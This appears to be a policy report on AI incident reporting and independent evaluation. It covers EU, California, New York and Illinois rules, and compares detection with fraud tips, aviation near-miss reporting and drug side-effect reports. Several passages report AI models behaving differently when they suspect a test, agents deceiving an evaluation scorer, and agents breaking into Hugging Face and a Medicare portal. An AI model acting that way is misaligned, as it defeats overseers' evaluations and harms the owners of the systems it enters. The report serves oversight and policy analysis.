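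The hardest problem is that models may recognise a test. METR saw Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its own alignment tests of Astra can show. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get a misleadingly good score. But an agent that believes its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it otherwise would, and UK AISI could not establish when its agents in July understood that their targets were real. Astra's 29.2% might therefore be too high or too low as a guide to its behaviour on real networks.

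Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of many agents, because more things can vary. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by examining records of real work. Apollo plans to check whether models tried to undermine their developers during OpenAI's internal use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Outside reports also help, since they mostly come from ordinary use. If customers keep reporting behaviour that evaluators rarely see, the evaluators should suspect that their tests are flawed.

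## Legal duties to report and to be evaluated: the EU code of practice and American state laws

OpenAI decided for itself how much METR could see of GPT-5.6 Sol, and when to write to the Australian government about the Medicare portal. The European Union and three American states now limit such choices. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must collect outside reports and bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions. California and New York require reports of serious incidents but let a developer rely on its own evaluations. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028, although the auditor will check the company's procedures and need not test its models.

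### Incident reports under the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of *general-purpose* models, which can perform many kinds of task, and the code of practice explains how to meet those duties. Independent experts drafted the code, and the AI Office published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission, the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers whose advanced models pose *systemic risk*. Such a risk comes with the most advanced capabilities and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale hacking, and the manipulation of large populations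 or important decision-makers.

Companies choose whether to sign the EU code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and that they can show compliance in other ways. The act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

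Signatories must track serious incidents involving their models. They must look beyond their own records to police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, business customers and other outsiders to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the developer or the authorities.

The code is less strict about which channels a developer opens. A signatory must consider anonymous reporting lines, incident forms and bug bounties, which the code gives as examples, but may decide against all three. The code is firmer about security flaws. It lists a secure channel for outside reports among the expected security measures, and a developer that omits it must achieve the same aim another way.

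How quickly the developer must send its first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

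The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report may have gaps as long as the developer records what it does not yet know. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that. A signatory therefore cannot wait to report an incident until it fully understands it, as OpenAI seems to have done in the Medicare case.

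That case also shows a gap in the code, which sets no deadline for telling the victim of a breach. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the Australian government about the access its staff had found. If the portal had belonged to an EU country and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had five days to tell the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach would not have counted toward that deadline. It is also hard to say whether a breach that exposed only non-public statistics is serious. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a law firm's briefing, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

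Incident reports can also lead to a new evaluation. Before a release, the developer sends the AI Office a *Model Report*, which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer must update this report if it has good reason to think the explanation no longer holds, such as a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, even another company's. After the attack on Hugging Face, a competitor with an equally capable model would have had grounds to review its own assessment.

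### When the code requires outside evaluators

Samwald and colleagues treat outside evaluation as an addition to the developer's own tests. Before a signatory to the code puts a model on the market, it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. Anyone who depends on the company financially is excluded. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and must be able to keep secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The code also mentions access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer must explain in its Model Report why it chose these evaluators.

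After release, the developer must still give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, to any chain of thought, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days (about six weeks). OpenAI's security bounty allows the company more time, with a target of 90 days. An outsider who happens to find a flaw is not one of these evaluators and still depends on the developer's own safe harbour.

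There are two exceptions to the duty before release. A developer may do without outside evaluators if its new model is a "similarly safe or safer model" than an earlier one, known as the *reference model*. It has to meet three conditions:

- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
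- It knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The other exception covers a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but could not appoint one. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

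### An invented developer

Suppose a company, Tarn, released its model Tarn 1 in March 2025, before the code was published, and wants to launch Tarn 2 in February 2027. The company has to consider each of the four risks separately, because a model can be similarly safe for one risk but not for another.

1. **Weapons.** Tarn 2 does no better than Tarn 1 on tests of dangerous laboratory knowledge, and nothing else about it affects this risk. Tarn may lawfully rely on its own evaluation.
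2. **Hacking.** Tarn 2 solves 45% of the test problems and Tarn 1 solved 20%. The exception does not apply. Tarn publishes a call for evaluators in October, chooses one of two qualified applicants, and gives it an unfiltered version for 20 business days.
3. **Loss of control.** Tarn 2 scores no higher on tests of evading oversight. But a better hacker could more easily break out of a test environment, so Tarn can foresee a new way of losing control. It asks the same evaluator to test for this too.
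4. **Manipulation.** The scores are equal, but Tarn 2 can make telephone calls, which gives it a new way to deceive people. Tarn needs an outside evaluator, and nobody qualified answers its call. It may now rely on its own evaluation, provided it leaves a wider margin for error and justifies this in its Model Report.

Tarn's position on manipulation would be much weaker if it had opened its call for evaluators ten days before the launch, because that would not count as an early search. The AI Office might also object if Tarn had offered evaluators only two days with the finished chatbot and then complained that no serious group applied.

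In May a security researcher writes to Tarn that an agent built on Tarn 2 has permanently disabled a water company's control system. Tarn's staff read the message on Monday and find it plausible, so the first report is due by Wednesday. Tarn must also reconsider its Model Report. If Tarn now has reason to think Tarn 2's hacking risk is unacceptable, it can no longer use Tarn 2 as the reference model for later versions. If a version already relies on Tarn 2, Tarn has six months to find another reference model for it or meet the full requirements. An outside report can therefore oblige a developer to bring in evaluators that the law had previously allowed it to do without.

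### California, New York and Illinois

The three states regulate *frontier models*, which are models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each state imposes heavier duties on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The table calls these companies large developers.

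| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days; outside evaluation before and after release, with exceptions | Act's duties since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | January 2026 |
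| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Incident reports within 72 hours; no independent audit | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent; annual independent audits of large developers | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | September 2026 |

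California requires a large developer releasing a frontier model to publish a summary of its risk assessments and of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A developer that involved none can say so and still release the model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments in an earlier version of the bill that would have required annual third-party audits, after giving the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

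SB 53 also lets members of the public report a critical safety incident directly to California's Office of Emergency Services, through the same mechanism that developers use. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model.

California legislators considered outside assessment in two other bills from 2025. The original version of SB 813 offered developers a defence against some lawsuits if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified their model. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state. Neither bill obliged developers to hire an auditor.

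New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The agreed version cut these to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when the company determines that one has occurred, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

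Governor Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they brought the act closer to California's law, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Developers may therefore face more specific duties later.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would be a good test of how broadly the state interprets "financial interest".

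The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

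The audit covers compliance with the act, especially the duty to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since the developer writes the framework, an auditor could find full compliance with a weak one without ever testing a model. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess these risks. Illinois can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises outside tests can therefore be fined for skipping them, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

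An audit of procedures can still find things that a model test would miss. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out its safety rules. For example, before on-call staff at OpenAI let a hacking test continue in June 2026, an auditor might have asked who had the authority to stop one.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies could use the same auditor for the accord and for Illinois law, if the auditor meets the state's conditions. But the accord is legally unenforceable, so no court can use it to make a company replace an auditor it has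 dismissed.

### Enforcement and incident figures

California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. New York and Illinois cannot fine anyone under their acts before 2027.

None of the states was due to publish incident figures by December 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029. Both states exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws, and reports made to authorities under the EU code are also confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot yet count the incidents developers have reported, or check whether a particular one, such as the attack on Hugging Face, is among them.

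Keeping reports secret probably makes developers more open with the authorities, but a competitor with the same flaw may not learn of it unless an official passes on the warning. Illinois allows its officials to send reports to the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security, but does not require them to warn other developers.

### Cost and duplicated reports

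Developers reasonably complain about duplicate reporting. After a serious cyberattack by one of its models, a company might have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, to the EU's AI Office within five days, and to California within 15 days. Its lawyers would have to decide for each authority whether the incident qualifies. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that the EU code's detailed guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with how a company already divides responsibility.

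Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice. If a company's lawyers doubt that it will, they will advise the company to write as little as possible.

The burden of paperwork is a weaker objection, at least for the first reports. Illinois requires a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement", and California requires nearly the same, so a frontier developer can send the same report to both states. The EU asks for much more, including an analysis of causes, but a competent developer would investigate the causes of a serious incident anyway.

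Outside evaluation is more burdensome. A month of testing before launch matters when a competitor may release a better model in the meantime, though evaluators can work while the developer runs its own tests. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with the duty. They can also use METR's (2025) public-domain template for a safety framework, which has headings for outside evaluators and similarly safe models.

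Federal rules could remove some of the duplication. New York may accept federal standards in place of its own incident reports, as Davis Polk explains. Illinois may accept them in place of its whole act, but only if they also require independent audits of a similar standard. The Trump administration would prefer no state rules. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the president issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, and Illinois passed its act against the administration's strong opposition.

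### Exceptions and thresholds

Critics of the EU code worry most about its exceptions to outside assessment. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes a first draft that called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". *Position Statement*, from the European think tank interface, argued that the code should require outside assessment by default and exempt only developers that could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. This would have made new evaluation groups more certain of finding work. The final code has almost the same exemption, but adds the one for similarly safe models.

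The additional exception is reasonable, because few groups can do this work and retesting every small update would waste much of their time. But a model can serve as a reference even if no outsider has tested it. It may have been on sale before July 2025, or it may have qualified for the exception itself. Suppose each new version scores one point higher than the last on a hacking test, and the developer considers each increase negligible. After ten versions, the score has risen by ten points. The AI Office receives the justification for each version and could object, but to see the total increase it would have to compare the latest model with the first.

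The code also has a gap for models that a company never sells. It requires outside evaluation before a model goes on the market, but during development a signatory may use lighter tests that it runs itself. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so this rule would not have brought in an outside evaluator beforehand. In California and Illinois, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, but these are still the developers' own assessments.

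The states also set a high threshold for incidents. Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's. Three of its four categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale used in SB 53's whistleblower rules. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face could qualify only under this last category, and lawyers could argue either way. The agents tried to deceive OpenAI's scorer during an evaluation, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke such deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. The remaining question would be whether the attack demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would almost certainly fall below the threshold. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches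 fits the Hugging Face attack better because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt, although it is less clear how the code applies to a model that was never on the market.

A revenue threshold spares start-ups an expensive audit, but a laboratory can train a very capable model with investors' money before it has many customers. Illinois bases its threshold on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company could release a dangerous model and grow rapidly without needing an auditor until the following year.

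Large companies may easily afford the penalties. Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to hire an auditor and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories. Delaying a launch could cost more than the penalty. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. According to Wilson Sonsini, both the Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, so a company whose systems an AI agent has entered would have to sue under another law.

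## Tips against audits: detection figures from fraud, aviation and medicines

A developer that releases a frontier model in California without any outside evaluation might defend that choice by arguing that it will hear about the risks anyway, from users, researchers, victims and staff. The argument has four premises:

1. Many observers see more than a few testers.
2. Real use reveals problems that tests miss.
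3. Reports arrive in time to prevent serious harm.
4. The developer acts on them.

It also depends on the unstated assumption that the reports will include whatever evaluators would have found. There are few figures on this for AI, but fraud examiners, aviation authorities and doctors have collected reports for decades.

### Do many observers see more?

The best-known figures supporting reports come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys its members about *occupational fraud*, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. External auditors checked the accounts of 83% of the victims, but external audits exposed only 2% of the frauds while tips exposed 43%, which makes tips look more than 20 times as effective.

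But these figures are shares of detected frauds. A method's detection rate is the share of all frauds that it catches, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many frauds there are. Suppose a country's companies suffer 1,000 frauds. Tips expose 43, external auditors two and other methods 55, while 900 go unnoticed. Tips then account for 43% of detected frauds but have a detection rate of only 4.3%. If better hotlines bring in tips about another 43 previously unnoticed frauds, the auditors' share of detected frauds falls from 2% to 1.4%, even though they find as many as before.

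The figures also count only the method that first exposed each fraud. If a clerk reports a fraud in March, the figures leave out the auditor who would have found it in December.

Such shares can easily mislead. ACFE claims that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. Allowing for this, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained ones to submit a successful tip.

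Planned checks, including external audits, internal audits, management reviews and monitoring, together exposed about 45% of the frauds, slightly more than tips did. Companies ran most of these checks themselves, so the figure is better evidence for searching systematically than for hiring outsiders.

Employees sent 55% of the tips. About a third came from outside the company, mainly from customers and suppliers, so outside tips exposed roughly 15% of all the frauds. Based on these figures, a developer should probably spend more effort on its whistleblowing channel than on its public feedback form.

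Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. Here too employees exposed more cases than auditors, but by a much smaller margin, and no group's share came close to the 43% that ACFE attributes to tips.

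The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Dyck and colleagues link this to an auditing standard of October 2002 that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, although auditors had other reasons to be careful after the scandals. Auditors' findings therefore seem to depend on what others expect them to look for. Anyone judging AI evaluators by their results should likewise ask how much time and access they had.

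### What does real use reveal?

Drug regulators use both sources. They normally require trials before they approve a medicine, then collect reports of side effects once it is on sale. They need the reports because side effects can occur even after extensive trials, as Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues note in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2023), a study of Ghana's reporting system.

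If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the medicine to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including a single case. When a million people take the medicine, about 100 will have the side effect, and some of their doctors may report it. This supports the premise that real use reveals what tests miss. So does the ChatGPT training-data flaw, which outsiders discovered more than half a year after release.

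But trials can reveal harms that reports miss. Suppose a medicine for elderly patients raises their risk of a heart attack over two years from 2% to 3%. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame the medicine, because some elderly patients have heart attacks anyway. In a trial with 3,000 people in each group, about 90 of those who took the medicine would have a heart attack, compared with about 60 of those who did not, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

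Some AI flaws are similarly invisible to any one person they affect. If a recruitment model marks women down by a few points, a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, but a tester can submit the same applications under men's and women's names and compare the scores.

Doctors and patients also fail to report most of the side effects they do see. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and colleagues that found under-reporting as high as 94% when reports were compared with closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices. It also cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme received reports of only about 27 (4%) of 674 episodes over six years.

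Reporting rates for adverse drug reactions vary a good deal. Staff at an Australian hospital had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5 to 10% of reactions are reported, but describes the true extent of under-reporting as unknown. Multiplying the number of reports by 10 or 20 therefore doesn't give a reliable count of patients harmed.

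The tenth of problems that get reported are not a random sample, so a developer can learn less from them than from a random tenth. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* explains that reporting may depend on how severe a reaction is, whether doctors already know about it, how new the medicine is, and whether the media have covered it. Reports can therefore increase without any change in the danger, as can incident counts drawn from the press. Buabeng and colleagues record that reports in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018. Improved reporting is a much more likely explanation than medicines becoming ten times as harmful.

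### Do reports arrive in time?

In ACFE's data, the typical fraud exposed by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with 18 months for one found by an external audit. Automated transaction monitoring and surveillance were faster still, catching the typical fraud after seven and six months respectively. A company can often recover from a year of false expense claims, but a year would be far too long to take to detect an AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did over a single weekend.

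Audits may also shorten frauds that they do not expose. Frauds lasted a median of eight months at companies that carried out surprise audits, compared with 16 months at companies that did not. A thief who expects an audit may stop early or take less. Companies with surprise audits probably have better controls in general, so the audits may not account for the whole difference.

Aviation handles the timing problem better because its reporting system collects reports of near misses, before an accident happens. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the programme in 1975 and asked NASA to receive the reports. The FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA.

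The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protections in detail. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and passes too close to another aircraft. She describes this on a NASA form, which has a strip with her name and contact details.

1. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with her name still on it.
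2. Otherwise, NASA may contact her with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy.
3. NASA deletes anything else that could identify her or the other people in the report.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly alerts the FAA and others who can deal with it.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the report or use it to punish her. If it learns of her mistake another way, for example from an air traffic controller, it can still find that she broke the rules. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was unintentional, she has no other violation on record from the previous five years, and she can prove with the stamped strip that she reported it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

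Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their own mistakes quickly. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality, and the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, reports more than 8,150 safety alerts. The independent body proposed in the "Right to Warn" letter could copy much of this by removing the names of laboratory staff from their reports and warning every developer with the same problem.

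The FAA kept its other sources of information. It still acts against pilots who turn out to be unqualified, and the programme does not replace the reports that other rules require. Near-miss reports also depend on someone noticing the near miss. The Australian government could not have warned OpenAI about the Medicare portal because it apparently had not noticed the intrusion. Customers' reports have a further limit, since they come only after release.

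### Does the developer act on them?

In ACFE's survey, 80% of the victims changed their controls after discovering the fraud. The other 20% had a median loss of $50,000, less than half the median for those that made changes, so some of them may reasonably have decided that changes weren't worth the cost.

These companies had a strong reason to act because the money was their own. When an AI system harms a stranger, the developer may instead gain from ignoring the report, or at least from delaying a costly repair. The cases Dyck and colleagues studied are a closer comparison, because the managers themselves were accused of the fraud. Of the employees who exposed such frauds under their own names, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. In 45% of all employee cases, the whistleblower's identity stayed hidden.

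Auditors also lost business when they exposed a client's fraud. They were more likely than other auditors to lose the client, and they did not gain enough new clients to make up for it. AI evaluators who depend on a developer for access to its next model face a similar pressure.

Money can change these incentives. Under an American law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers. The law mainly affects healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The successful claimants in the study collected $46.7 million on average, far more than any AI bug bounty pays.

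Rewards bring in more reports but do not make the recipient act on them. OpenAI received three internal warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and failed to connect them. Evaluators cannot force a developer to act either, but if they are free to publish their findings, customers and regulators can see what the developer was told and judge its response.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

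A developer that uses both sources can estimate how many problems neither has found. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. A biologist catches some fish from a lake, marks them and puts them back. If a third of her next catch is marked, she concludes that she marked about a third of the fish in the lake.

Suppose evaluators find 30 flaws in a model and outside reports reveal 40, with 12 flaws in both sets. The evaluators found 12 of the 40 reported flaws, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all flaws, their 30 must be 30% of the total, which is therefore

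$$\hat{N} = \frac{30 \times 40}{12} = 100$$

The developer knows of 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 flaws, so the estimate implies that 42 remain undiscovered. It relies on several assumptions:

- The flaws stay the same throughout. If the developer retrains the model between the evaluation and the reports, the two sources are examining different things.
- Staff can tell when an evaluator and a customer are describing the same flaw.
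- The two sources work independently, so a flaw that evaluators find is no more likely than any other to turn up in a report.
- For at least one of the sources, every flaw is equally easy to find.

Even if all of these hold, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 flaws. The last two assumptions usually fail, because some flaws are conspicuous to everybody. Here is a model that gives exactly the same counts but has many more flaws:

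| | Conspicuous flaws | Hidden flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist in the model | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Evaluators find | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Outsiders report | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Both find | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The estimate is still 100, but the model has 220 flaws, and 162 of them remain undiscovered. The two sources have mostly found the same easy flaws, and this large overlap makes it look as though they have found most of the flaws in the model.

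The developer could reduce the error by estimating the two groups separately. This gives 10 × 20 / 10 = 20 conspicuous flaws and 20 × 20 / 2 = 200 hidden ones, both of which are correct. But staff would have to sort the flaws into the right groups, and the second estimate depends on an overlap of only two flaws. With an overlap of one, it would double to 400.

The estimate can also be too high. If evaluators test for help with weapons while customers report invented facts, their findings will rarely overlap, which inflates the estimate. Staff also inflate it if they fail to recognise that two reports describe the same flaw. The method cannot count flaws that neither source could have found, such as those in a research model that only the developer's staff use.

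In the original example, a developer without evaluators would have missed 18 of the 58 known flaws, and one without outside reports would have missed 28. Outside reports caught more flaws, but the replacement argument requires them to include everything the evaluators found, and they did not. The count also treats all flaws as equal. If one of those 18 would help someone make a weapon, it could matter more than all 28 that the evaluators missed.

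### What experts thought in 2024

In their 2024 survey, Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to choose, from 27 measures, the ten that would work best together against large-scale risks. Almost two-thirds included outside audits before release. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections were also among the most popular choices, so many of the experts evidently wanted several of these measures at once. They thought less of measures that relied entirely on the company's own processes.

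Many of the experts compared incident reporting to aviation's system, and several wanted near misses reported too. One warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people who read them. Experts also worried that audits lack standard methods and that auditors might not be independent or competent enough.

The survey recorded opinions from before the incidents of 2026 and is not evidence that the measures work. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed it. Industry staff were especially unlikely to answer, so the results provide little information about how practical the measures seemed to the people who would have to carry them out.

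### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Fraud differs from most AI flaws because the fraudster always knows about it, and a colleague may notice a forged invoice. A model can memorise private data or learn to deceive its testers without anyone knowing. Tips should therefore work less well for AI than for fraud, except where staff have already seen the problem and managers are ignoring it.

Most people who report aviation incidents are trained professionals who can recognise a near miss. They also have licences to lose, which makes the FAA's waiver valuable to them. Chatbot users have no such training or licence. AI laboratory staff are more like pilots, but they mainly fear their employer, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would not stop a company from dismissing them.

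A medicine stays chemically the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but a developer may change a model several times a year, so both evaluations and reports can be out of date within months. Unlike a medicine, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, and GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. People also look for flaws in AI models in order to exploit them, a danger that medicines mostly lack. Someone who finds a way to make a model help with cyberattacks may prefer to keep it secret, so the most dangerous flaws could be among the least reported.

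Unlike drug companies, which cannot examine every patient, developers can make up for some under-reporting by searching their logs, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach. This works only for kinds of harm that leave a trace in the logs and that someone thinks to search for.
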